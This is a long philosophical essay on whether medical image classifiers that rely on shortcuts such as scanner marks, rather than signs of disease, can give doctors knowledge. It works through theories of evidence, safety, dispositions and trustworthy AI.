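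Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspects that people find the evidence in such cases lacking because it has no causal connection to the fact in question. In her version, a taxi causes the accident, and six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to a firm called Red Cab. If the taxi looked red to a witness, that would supply the connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also supply one, because the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. So would a second crash a few streets away by a drunk driver in a red taxi, because his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

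Thomson was writing about lawsuits, but the same causal connections matter in diagnosis, where evidence can be an effect of the disease, a cause of it or an effect of the same cause. She also saw that statistical evidence can have such a connection. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, the difference suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant. So a classifier's outputs aren't suspect merely because it learned from statistics.

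In the taxi case, the driver could see that a taxi was coming at her, but not its colour. Her testimony has the right connection with the claim that a taxi caused the accident, but not with the claim that a red one did, because a taxi's colour is not what makes it look like a taxi. Similarly, if a classifier uses metal tokens as a shortcut, its output has the right connection with the hospital the patient attended, but gives only statistical evidence about the patient's lungs.

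Thomson thinks causal evidence matters because it can guarantee a conclusion, not because it makes the conclusion more probable. She imagines two men who independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five. A single pellet kills him. It is 95% probable that the first man fired it, but if a jury convicted him of murder on that basis, a true verdict would be just luck. The jury would lack a guarantee, which is roughly a set of facts that would be absent or different if the verdict were false. Anyone who says "I know" invites other people to rely on her, so the more they stand to lose, the surer she must be that she has such a guarantee. On this view, a hospital that displays "pneumonia" without qualification invites its doctors to take a risk they may not know about.

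Enoch and colleagues note that few philosophers now accept a general causal theory of knowledge. They look instead at what would have happened if the facts had been different. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better, other things being equal, not that knowledge always requires sensitivity.

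In the earlier example of the sign and the mark, the M rule follows the scanner's mark, and its outputs are insensitive. If a patient it correctly classifies as sick had instead been well but had gone to the same scanner, it would still have classified her as sick. The S rule, which follows the sign in the lungs, would probably have classified her as healthy.

In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith raises two problems for sensitivity as a legal standard. First, a witness may tell the truth about the bus but have a secret grudge that would have led her to blame Blue Bus whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge may properly accept it. Second, suppose 100 people, including Joe, walk out of a looted shop with televisions, and only one of them paid. If Joe stole his on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without a television,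 the evidence against him is sensitive, but it is still wrong to convict him on the 99% figure.

The grudge is less of a problem for classifiers, because a developer can run a classifier again on an edited image, whereas a court can't rerun an accident to find out what a witness would have said. Joe's case has a medical counterpart. Suppose nurses send anyone who looks very ill to a portable scanner that leaves a distinctive mark on its images, and a classifier detects illness by reading that mark. If an ill patient had been well, she would have gone to the ordinary scanner and the classifier would have called her healthy. The classifier is therefore sensitive to her illness, but only because it repeats a nurse's judgement, much like the classifier that detects collapsed lungs from chest tubes.

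Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, also points out that sensitivity, unlike causal grounding, can depend on a classifier's threshold. If developers set a cancer classifier's threshold low to avoid missing cancers, it gives more false alarms, which makes it more doubtful that a positive output is sensitive. Raising the threshold would reduce this doubt, but the tumour would affect the output by the same route at either setting.

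Smith asks instead how much explanation an error would need. In his term, evidence gives a claim "normic support" if having the evidence when the claim is false would need more explanation than having it when the claim is true. A lottery ticket that wins against the odds needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win. But if a witness is wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as that she hallucinated or lied, or that another company had painted its bus blue.

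This describes the difference between the two rules well for someone who understands them. If the M rule classifies a healthy patient as sick, the error needs no further explanation, because some healthy people go to that hospital. If the S rule makes the same error, something other than the disease has produced a sign in her lungs, and a doctor can look for it. But Smith ties the standard to the evidence that a court or a believer has. A doctor who has good reason to think that a classifier relies on signs in the lungs is much like the court with the secretly biased witness. For her, a wrong output would need an explanation, and there is one, because the classifier was using the scanner's mark. Under normic support, she therefore seems excusable, while the developer who knows about the mark does not. This is a sensible way to assign fault, but premise 4 still needs a condition that depends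 on how the classifier works and not on what its user has heard.

### Safety, and which cases are close

Many philosophers think that such a condition exists but deny that it is sensitivity. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) describes a man who drops a bag down the rubbish chute in his block of flats and, a few minutes later, believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this, yet he would have believed the same thing if the bag had stuck on the third floor, so his belief is insensitive.

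His belief is safe, however, which means that it could not easily have been false. More exactly, a belief is safe if it is true in all the close possible cases in which the person forms it in the same way. Sensitivity instead concerns what the person would believe if the facts were different. A lot would have to change for the bag to stick in a clear chute, but very little would have to change if there were a snag halfway down, and then we would no longer want to say that he knows. Very little would have to change for a lottery ticket to win, either. Pritchard concludes that an error can be extremely improbable and still be a close possibility.

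He adds one refinement that is needed to apply safety to classifiers. If a broken calculator shows random numbers and happens to give 156 for 12 × 13, the answer could not have been false, because arithmetic could not have been different, but believing it still isn't knowledge. So safety must also cover other beliefs that the person might easily have formed in the same way. The same applies to a program that outputs "no disease" for nearly everyone. Even if a patient is so healthy that the output could hardly have been wrong, a belief based on it is unsafe, because the program would have given the same output for the sick person behind her in the queue.

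People can form safe beliefs from the output of a learned classifier. Grindrod calls beliefs formed from a learning algorithm's output "computational beliefs" and gives the example of Google Maps, which detects traffic jams from the movement of phones. For it to report a jam on a clear road, many phones would have to be moving slowly along the road without being in cars. Grindrod also argues that the algorithm could not easily have processed the same data differently. That is true but does little to establish safety, since the M rule never varies either. The traffic report is safe because the data could not easily have been misleading.

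Suppose a woman has pneumonia, her X-ray carries the mark, and the M rule correctly classifies her as having pneumonia. She could easily have had only a bad cold and gone to the same scanner, and the M rule would then have wrongly given the same output. So a belief that she has pneumonia isn't safe if it comes from the M rule.

That verdict assumes that the case of the bad cold is close, and it is hard to say in general what makes a case close. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't work. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel would have changed, but the situation would have been almost the same. Vandenburgh also imagines a hacker putting an X-ray identical to a sick patient's into a healthy patient's record. The two patients' situations are far apart even though their images are the same.

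He suggests instead that a possibility is close if it is probable enough, given the output. His example is a classifier that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because each patient it identifies as having Covid might easily have been one with SARS.

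This handles SARS well, but it gives odd results for the sign and the mark. In the training pool, 5% of the patients whom the M rule calls sick are healthy, compared with 10% of those whom the S rule calls sick. If we count being healthy as a single possibility and set the threshold at 7%, diagnoses based on the scanner's mark are safe, while those based on the sign in the patient's lungs are not. A threshold also makes the lottery belief safe once there are enough tickets, though Pritchard says it is unsafe. If closeness instead depends on how little would have to change, the M rule is unsafe, as premise 4 requires. But healthy patients with the sign are common enough that the S rule may be unsafe too. Safety therefore supports the argument only on this second reading of "close", and on that reading much ordinary diagnosis may also be unsafe.

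The SARS example has a well-known precedent in a case Goldman published in 1976. A man drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like real barns from the road. By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is excellent, and the barn causes his belief in the normal way. But he could so easily have been looking at a front that many philosophers deny he knows it is a barn, even though he would know this, with the same eyesight, in a district without fakes.

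If that is right, nobody can tell whether a classifier provides knowledge by examining only the classifier. Two hospitals could run the same network on the same X-ray and get the same correct answer for the same good reason, and only one would have knowledge. Causal grounding would also not be enough for knowledge, because the driver's belief is causally grounded without being knowledge.

Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to deliberate deception. Someone could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at zebras. Likewise, a network's outputs can be safe even if tiny alterations to an image could fool it. Their safety depends on whether anyone is likely to make such alterations where the network is used, and a hospital may protect itself by controlling who can access its images.

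### A thermometer that is never wrong

Pritchard describes a man called Temp who finds out the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading drifts at random. However, a helper hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks, makes sure the room is at the temperature the thermometer shows. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true and very safe, but he still does not seem to know the temperature. In Pritchard's words, his beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit", because the helper adjusts the room to match the reading, when the reading should depend on the temperature of the room.

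Pritchard thinks no improved version of safety could deal with this case. Conditions like safety and sensitivity require belief and fact to agree across a range of possible cases, and two things can agree equally well whichever of them explains the other. He concludes that knowledge also requires the person to be right through her own cognitive ability. She doesn't have to understand that ability. In the standard example, a person who can sort male chicks from female ones without being able to say how can still know which are which. His condition therefore gives no reason to reject a classifier merely because nobody can follow its calculation.

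Something close to Temp's situation could arise with a real classifier. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict which borrowers will default, then charges those people so much interest that nearly all of them do, while nearly everyone else repays. The predictions come true year after year, but they would also come true if the bank had chosen the names at random. A loan officer would be mistaken to conclude from this record that the classifier could recognise people who were already bad risks.

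Temp also shows that the definition of causal grounding as a causal connection that explains correctness is too broad. The thermometer is causally connected to the room through the helper, and that connection explains why the reading is correct, so the definition, taken literally, would include it. The definition must also require the connection to run from the target to the output, or from a common cause of both, and not from the output to the target.

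Even a belief caused by the fact that makes it true may not be knowledge. Pritchard borrows the case of Alvin, who has a brain lesion whose only odd effect is to make him believe that he has a brain lesion. The lesion causes the belief, and the belief can't be false, but Alvin doesn't know it's true because the belief has nothing to do with his abilities.

One could resist the conclusion about Temp by describing his method as reading a broken thermometer. People who use that method nearly always do so without a hidden helper and are often wrong, so his belief would be unsafe. But this reply depends on choosing one description of his method over another, which is the generality problem again. One could also insist that Temp does know the temperature, which Pritchard calls a desperate course. It is less desperate if someone tells Temp about the helper, since he could then work out the temperature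 from the reading. So part of the problem may be that he is mistaken about why the reading is right, as the loan officer is about the bank's predictions.

### Whether knowledge is too much to ask

Many useful tools don't give us knowledge of the outcome we care about. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain doesn't let anyone know that it will rain, but people sensibly take umbrellas. Enoch and colleagues accept that a delicatessen's bad record is reason enough to avoid its sandwiches, even though no one can know from that record that today's are bad.

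Vandenburgh can agree with all this, because premise 1 limits his argument to people who accept an output as true. A doctor who reads "70% chance of pneumonia" and orders a blood test hasn't accepted that the patient has pneumonia, though she may well know that the chance is 70%. Thomson similarly says that "it is highly probable" commits a speaker to much less than "I know".

This suggests that doctors could act on probabilities without full belief, provided the probabilities are well calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the patients given a probability of 70% turn out to have the disease. But a shortcut can also produce well-calibrated probabilities. In the pneumonia study, a program that gave every Mount Sinai image a probability of 34% and every NIH image 1.2% would have been calibrated almost exactly, at least by the study's labels, without using any information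 about the lungs. Its figures might help Mount Sinai decide how many beds to prepare, but they would be useless for deciding which of two Mount Sinai patients to treat first, since both would get 34%.

A more serious objection is that preferring knowledge to accuracy looks perverse. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children, one that tries to convict only people it knows to be guilty or one that doesn't meet this standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They think that choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism". They believe courts should be wary of statistical evidence because of the incentives that legal rules create, but this reason doesn't carry over to germs, which don't respond to incentives. The same complaint would apply to a hospital that replaced the M rule with the less accurate S rule merely because the S rule's correct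 answers are better founded, when conditions were going to stay the same.

A doctor seldom has to choose between the sign and the mark, because she can use both. On the earlier figures, the two disagree about 140 of every 1,000 patients. If she orders a further test for those 140, and the test is always right, she will make 5 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of the 50 she would make by following the mark alone. She can't tell from the M rule's output alone which patients to test. So Vandenburgh's concern with when people may stop inquiring has some value even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

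One can also reject premise 2 and hold that justified belief is enough. Grindrod adopts the weaker principle that one may act on a justified belief, whether or not it is knowledge. The woman who looked at the stopped clock was not foolish if she then left for her train. Defenders of the knowledge norm usually reply that she was blameless, which is different from believing as one ought. Similarly, a doctor may be blameless for believing a classifier that relies on the scanner's mark, and the hospital may still have good reason to replace the classifier.

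Finally, a stable shortcut may produce safe beliefs. Suppose people use a bird classifier where warblers almost never appear over water. If it reports a gull whenever it detects water, it will be right, and could not easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh nevertheless counts it as unsafe, because it would call a warbler over the same water a gull. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of deception and distribution shift, which counts only changes that people can expect to meet in use. If a warbler over water is close enough to matter merely because we can imagine it, painted mules should matter to visitors at an ordinary zoo. If it isn't close enough, the classifier's reports of gulls are safe, and premise 4 needs support from something other than safety. The obvious candidate is the requirement, drawn from Temp's thermometer, that the bird itself must help to explain the output.

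## Whether an accurate classifier has the disposition it is meant to have

If a bird classifier's reports of gulls fall short of knowledge even though they can't easily be wrong, the reason may be that the classifier lacks the ability to recognise gulls. Many philosophers take abilities to be dispositions, or something close to them. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. A classifier can also be right for years without having the ability its makers intended.

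### Frequency and propensity

"Reliable" can refer to a frequency, meaning that a process actually produces mostly true beliefs, or to a propensity, meaning that it would produce mostly true beliefs, counting cases that never come up. Goldman noticed the ambiguity in 1979 and thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to settle it.

Frequency and propensity differ most obviously when a record is short. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier on ten patients, gets ten correct answers and then closes. The frequency of success is 100%, but a classifier that tends to be right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of producing that record, and one that tends to be right 80% of the time has an 11% chance. A classifier that nobody has used has no record, though it may have a strong tendency to be right.

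Accuracy, defined as the probability of a correct answer on a new case from the population, is a propensity in this sense, but not one of the classifier alone. An accuracy of 95% reflects the mix of patients, not randomness in the network. In the earlier example, the M rule, which follows the scanner's mark, is right 95% of the time in the training pool and 50% of the time at a hospital that assigns its scanners at random, even though the program is the same. To find out what the program itself is disposed to do, we have to ask how it would respond in particular circumstances, and why.

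### Finks, masks and mimics

According to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed, an object is disposed to give response R to stimulus C if and only if it would give R if C occurred. For example, a lump of sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out three kinds of counterexample. C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead and is not disposed to conduct. A reversed version makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor approaches, so the wire is disposed to conduct although the conditional "it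 would conduct if a conductor touched it" is false.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it.

A mimic makes a thing respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam would come and tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it doesn't seem to be disposed to.

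All three can happen to diagnostic software. A worthless program could be connected to a service that replaces it with an excellent network whenever an X-ray arrives. Every test would go well, but the original program can't diagnose anything. A hospital could mask a network's ability to recognise opacities in the lungs by compressing its images so heavily that the opacities disappear. The network would fail there without having lost its ability. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a classifier never had the ability to detect the disease.

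On Lewis's more careful analysis, an object is disposed to give R in response to C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to give R. B is the disposition's causal basis. For a fragile glass it is the molecular structure, and for a trained network it is presumably the network's structure and parameters. This analysis handles Martin's wires because the dead wire has no suitable property until the device supplies one.

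The analysis doesn't exclude the styrofoam dish from counting as fragile, because the dish's structure produces the sound that brings the man who breaks it. Lewis answered that fragile things break through a certain "direct and standard process", which doesn't involve a bystander breaking them.

### Whether a shortcut classifier mimics detection

The classifier that detects collapsed lungs from chest tubes closely resembles the dish. The doctor who inserts the tube corresponds to the man who hates styrofoam, because she has already detected the collapsed lung.

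The M rule is further from having the disposition. If the stimulus is the patient's disease, Lewis's analysis excludes the M rule even without requiring a "standard process", because the disease and the program don't jointly cause the output. The scanner's mark would have been on the image whether or not the patient had the disease. If the stimulus is the image, the M rule easily satisfies the analysis, but only for a disposition to respond to marks.

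A defender of the M rule can answer that dispositions often depend on surroundings. A key that can open a front door loses that power when someone changes the lock. In *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, Siscoe discusses an example from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman in which two castles are exact duplicates, but the one nearer the front line is more vulnerable. By the same reasoning, the M rule could be disposed to give correct answers about the disease in the training pool but not elsewhere.

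Sungho Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple conditional analysis, describe the styrofoam dish in a similar way. They hold that the dish is disposed to break when struck, as long as the man is nearby, but that it lacks a different disposition, to break when struck in his absence. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that neither defence succeeds. Lewis rejected the same treatment of Martin's dead wire. He thought that a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties, and an exact duplicate of the wire with no device attached would plainly be dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to reconcile with his own answer about the dish, which allows one to say that it is disposed to break while the man is nearby.

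In any case, an objection to the M rule that appeals to intrinsic properties would also apply to the S rule, which follows the sign in the lungs. A copy of the S rule would detect nothing in a world where the disease left no sign. Both programs are intrinsically disposed only to respond to patterns of pixels, and both need a suitable environment to classify disease correctly.

A better reason to deny that the M rule detects the disease is that some limited dispositions are too easy to have. In a ward where everyone has pneumonia, a program that always answers "pneumonia" is always right, but nobody would say it can detect pneumonia there. The comparison is a little unfair because the M rule gives different answers to different patients, but its answer doesn't change when the same patient becomes ill.

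Manley and Wasserman say that an object is disposed to respond to a condition in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where that condition occurs. This allows for exceptions. A concrete block that breaks only when it lands on one corner in a particular way isn't fragile. Likewise, a network that mistakes one doctored image of a panda for a gibbon may still be able to recognise pandas.

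But the proportion depends on how we generate the cases. If we draw sick patients from the training pool, the M rule classifies 95% of them as sick, compared with 90% for the S rule. If we instead make everyone in the pool sick without changing the scanners, as in the earlier thought experiment, the M rule classifies only half of them as sick, while the S rule still classifies 90% correctly. So the M rule has the disposition if "a case of disease" means another sick patient from the pool, but not if it means the same patient, made sick.

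In the ordinary sense of the word, a classifier seems to detect a disease only if its output depends on the disease itself. A smoke alarm that sounded at seven every evening, in a house where someone burned dinner at seven every evening, wouldn't be detecting smoke. It would be perfectly accurate, and its owners could rely on it while the cooking stayed the same. But the alarm would be responding only to the time, so it would stay silent if a fire started at midnight.

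The M rule is still disposed to be right wherever the mark and the disease go together. This is useful for a hospital to know, as long as the description includes that condition. The label "detects pneumonia" omits it, and a hospital that buys the software doesn't also get the arrangement of scanners and patients that made the M rule accurate.

### Success that manifests competence

Ernest Sosa bases his theory of knowledge on the difference between succeeding and succeeding through ability. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill, but it is apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target by luck. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that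 is true because the believer is competent.

Siscoe reports that Sosa defines a competence as "a disposition (ability) to succeed when one tries". The M rule has something like a competence to tell one scanner's images from another's, and its correct answers about scanners manifest that competence. For its answers about the disease to be correct too, most of the sick patients in the pool must have gone to one hospital, and the program has no effect on where patients go.

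The pool's arrangement is stable, unlike the gusts, so it is more like a range where a steady wind carries a poor archer's arrows onto the target every day. Sosa's early work (1991) gives some support to calling such an archer competent there. It defines an intellectual virtue, relative to an environment, as a disposition to believe correctly about a certain field of propositions. Taken literally, this definition means that a believer who used the M rule would have a virtue relative to the pool.

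Sosa's later account makes this harder to accept. A complete competence has three parts. For a driver, these are her basic skill, being awake and sober, and a suitable road. On an icy road she keeps her skill but can't drive safely. A dry road lets her use a skill she has, whereas the pool's arrangement makes up for a skill that the M rule lacks. But this reading depends on an intuitive grasp of what it is for success to manifest a competence. Sosa treats manifestation as basic and explains it by example.

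The requirement also differs from safety. Sosa accepts that the man who looks at a real barn among fakes has knowledge of a basic kind, because his true belief manifests good eyesight. Similarly, a network that recognised Covid from the lungs could give an apt diagnosis in a hospital full of SARS patients, even though it might easily have been wrong. The doctors there would have good reason to want safety as well. Conversely, in Pritchard's example, Temp reads a broken thermometer while a helper adjusts the room's temperature to match it, so his beliefs are safe but manifest no competence.

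### What a test of a capability has to show

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the idea of "trying" to machines. They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried." The quotation marks are theirs, and the paper doesn't assume that models are agents. Their main example is large language models, but much of what they write about testing applies to any classifier.

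Testing a capability requires a set of queries and a condition for success on each. In their example, someone tests whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries by showing him vases and comparing his verdicts with what is already known about them. For a pneumonia classifier, the queries would be patients, the inputs would be their X-rays, and success would be agreement with the labels.

Harding and Sharadin judge these choices by standards borrowed from psychology, including that a test of one ability should be sufficiently distinct from tests of other abilities. If every forgery in Kevin's test had come from the same dealer and still carried his sticker, the test would fail this standard, because Kevin could pass by recognising stickers. The combined test in the pneumonia study had the same fault. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital did well on it, so a high score was weak evidence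 of an ability to detect pneumonia.

They also ask for ecological validity, which means that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Testing the M rule on the training pool would meet this standard if doctors used the rule only on patients from that pool. A test can therefore match the conditions of use and still fail to separate two abilities, which makes a shortcut easy to miss.

Success can depend on more than a model's outputs. Many capabilities require a model to track particular properties of its input, and Harding and Sharadin allow a tester to require certain internal representations or computations. A tester who did so might deny that the M rule can detect disease even in the pool. The proposal therefore doesn't decide between the two sides by itself, but under it both sides must say what they count as success.

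It also helps with the case of the worthless program that a service replaces whenever an X-ray arrives. Harding and Sharadin regard a model's boundary as largely conventional, and suggest counting a surrounding component as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. If the replacement service is always running, the program and the service together can diagnose pneumonia. A wider boundary doesn't help the M rule in the same way, because the disease has no influence on the system's answer even if we count the scanners as part of the system.

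### Obligations that come from functions

A disposition to read marks reliably is useful in a program for sorting images by scanner, but it is a defect in a diagnostic program because that program has a different purpose. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, base their account of trustworthiness on this point. On their account, something is maximally trustworthy to do a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil its obligations to do that task. It is trustworthy outright if it comes close enough to that maximum, and the context determines both how close it must come and which tasks matter. For example, a hospital's patients and its investors may have different tasks in mind.

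A machine's obligations come from its functions. Its design function is what its designers intended it to do. Something has an etiological function if things of its type did something beneficial in the past that helps explain why they still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors. Knives have both kinds, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because they cut.

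Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function takes priority over the design function when the two conflict. They imagine a cancer program whose design makes it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed but is still untrustworthy, because people keep cancer programs around to recognise tumours.

On their account, whether a shortcut classifier functions properly depends on how one describes its functions. By the standard of design, a thing functions properly if it works as its designers intended. But nobody designs the rule a learned classifier follows, because developers choose the examples and a measure of error, and training finds the rule. The M rule isn't working as intended if the developers wanted a program that diagnoses the disease from the lungs, however well it scores, but it is working very well if they wanted only outputs that match the labels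 on new images from the pool. Most developers of medical software presumably want a program that diagnoses from the lungs and would be dismayed to learn about the mark.

The etiological verdict depends on which type the classifier belongs to. Considered as a diagnostic program, the M rule is much like the program that misses simple tumours, because diagnostic programs survive by helping doctors find disease. But if a company releases a new version every year and always keeps the one with the highest score on the pooled test, this line of software survives because it reads marks, and the M rule does exactly what its predecessors did.

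Simion and Kelp could reply that an etiological function requires a benefit, and that a doctor gains nothing from learning which scanner her hospital uses. This is convincing for a doctor at one hospital, but less so for the pool as a whole, where the M rule gives more correct answers than the S rule. A program for a new disease also has no successful ancestors of its own, so the first Covid classifiers either had no etiological function or inherited one from some broader type. Choosing that type looks a lot like the generality problem for belief-forming processes. The same difficulty arises when some philosophers use functions to explain what an internal state is about.

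### The symposium on Simion and Kelp

The *Asian Journal of Philosophy* published four commentaries on this account, and Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, replied to them.

Fei Song defends the view that trust requires good will and can therefore be betrayed. She argues that if Simion and Kelp are right, machines can betray us, which seems absurd. She prefers to place trust in networks of people and machines, where the people have good will and the machines are merely reliable. Song, Savulescu and Dunn later revisited the network account in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026).

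Kelp and Simion answer that people ordinarily say they trust one car and distrust another, and that Song would have to explain why they are all mistaken. They also doubt that betrayal by a machine is absurd. They take betrayal to be the failure of an expectation that rests on a norm, and machines do have norms. If a colleague who usually brings extra sandwiches stops doing so, you may be disappointed but have no right to feel betrayed, because he had no duty to bring them. They add that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it has good will and every machine is reliable. Their reply about betrayal stretches the word a good deal, but that matters little here, since the epistemic question of trust doesn't depend on whether betrayal is possible.

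In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Dong-yong Choi questions whether having a function creates an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being to navigate vehicles all her life, and she survives because she is good at it. She has no obligation to navigate, and it is hard to see why a satellite navigation system, which also exists because someone designed it to navigate and it does so well, should have one.

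Kelp and Simion reply that a function creates only a conditional obligation, which is to fulfil the function when working normally in normal conditions. A navigation system that nobody installs has therefore not violated it. This reply narrows the obligation but doesn't explain where it comes from or answer the case of the bioengineered navigator. For classifiers, it may be enough to replace "obligation" with "standard", since a stopped clock can fall short of the standard for clocks without having wronged anybody.

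Choi also argues that a device that is not obliged to navigate, but is just as strongly disposed to, would be at least as trustworthy as one that is obliged to. Kelp and Simion reply that on most accounts, acts beyond the call of duty are still obligatory in some sense, and that where they aren't, they don't affect trustworthiness. For example, a nursery that gives children a sticker every Friday may be nicer than one that doesn't, but it isn't more trustworthy.

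J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both object that a system's function can be bad. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. If it does this extremely well by promoting conspiracy theories, Simion and Kelp's account seems to make it maximally trustworthy. Carter points out that Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only the function of representing the world accurately, but then programs that write code, for example, could never be trustworthy.

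Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that this makes it trustworthy at anything else. A gangster who promptly carries out every murder his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. The M rule could similarly be called trustworthy at reading marks but untrustworthy at diagnosis. That seems right, but it means a doctor learns little from hearing that a program is trustworthy unless the task is specified.

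Nyrup would derive a machine's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it joins. Kelp and Simion object that this would subject factory robots to moral norms merely because they have replaced human workers. They think moral norms govern how people use a machine, not how trustworthy it is. But Nyrup's proposal has an advantage when a classifier relies on a shortcut. When a doctor asks a colleague to read an X-ray, she expects an opinion based on the image of the lungs, so that she can combine it with what she already knows about the patient. A program that replaces the colleague would have to meet that expectation, and the M rule doesn't, even where it is more accurate than the colleague.

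### Whether dispositions add anything to reliability

Sosa, John Greco and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio have used dispositions to repair process reliabilism. Siscoe argues that this achieves nothing. He reduces their proposals to the claim that a belief is justified if and only if it results from a disposition to believe the truth about the matter. He then tests that claim against well-known problems for reliabilism, using four accounts of dispositions: the simple conditional analysis, a version that adds normal conditions, Manley and Wasserman's analysis, and the view that dispositions can't be analysed.

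One problem is the case of Alvin, whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. His belief seems unjustified, especially after a doctor has mistakenly told him that his brain is healthy. Greco hoped that the lesion would not count as a disposition, because dispositions are stable. But Alvin could have had the lesion since birth, and it produces a true belief every time, so on all the usual analyses it counts as a disposition to believe the truth.

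The opposite problem concerns someone a demon has deceived about everything. Her beliefs seem as justified as ours, since everything appears to her as it does to us. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that she is still disposed to believe the truth and that the demon masks this disposition, much as pillows can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Siscoe replies that if the nearest possible cases determine her dispositions, she lacks this one, because the demon deceives her in those cases too. If normal conditions determine them, the analysis has trouble with justified mistakes made in normal conditions. He imagines Julie, who reads in a reputable newspaper that striking a powerful pose raises testosterone. She is justified in believing it even if it is false, and nothing about her situation is abnormal.

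The generality problem also remains. A person who sees a street lamp at night uses both her eyesight, which is good, and her night vision, which is poor. Calling these dispositions doesn't determine which one produced her belief.

Defenders have added further conditions, for example that the disposition must be a good one in the actual world or must fit well with the rest of the person's thinking. Siscoe points out that a reliabilist can add the same conditions to reliable processes, so any improvement they bring would not be due to dispositions.

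This is a strong argument against the proposals he discusses, all of which define the relevant disposition by its results. A disposition to believe the truth, with no restriction on how, is very close to a propensity to be right, so it probably has the same problems as reliability.

The argument has less force against using dispositions to criticise shortcut classifiers. Siscoe confines it to justification and leaves open whether dispositions help to explain knowledge, and the case against shortcuts is strongest when it concerns knowledge. The brain lesion is also less troubling considered as an instrument, since a neurologist who knew what it did could treat the patient's belief as an excellent test for the lesion. The belief seems faulty because the patient has no reason to hold it and good reason to give it up, which is a fault in the patient and not in the lesion as a detector.

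A reliabilist can still adapt Siscoe's reply and say that reliability can explain anything that a disposition to detect disease explains. For the M rule, she would have to measure reliability over cases in which a patient's health changes while the scanner stays the same. The M rule is unreliable over those cases, so she could reject it without mentioning dispositions. But those aren't the cases in the held-out test, and defining reliability as a proportion of correct outputs gives her no reason to prefer them.

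## Over which cases reliability should be measured

The M rule classifies patients by a scanner's mark, and its reliability depends on which cases one counts. Reliabilists have mostly left that choice open. Durán quotes the philosopher William Alston, who holds that a reliable instrument usually gives favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases". Vandenburgh writes that, for a reliabilist, the chance of forming a true belief equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". A doctor still has to find out which cases those are.

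### One output, many processes

Process reliabilism ties a belief's justification to the reliability of the process that produced it. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) point out that the chain of events behind a belief happens only once, so it makes little sense to call it reliable. Only a kind of process can be reliable, and every chain of events belongs to many kinds. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She has used her eyesight, which is fairly reliable, and she has recognised a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable still. But she has also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and people are generally bad at that. The generality problem is to say which of these kinds determines whether her belief is justified.

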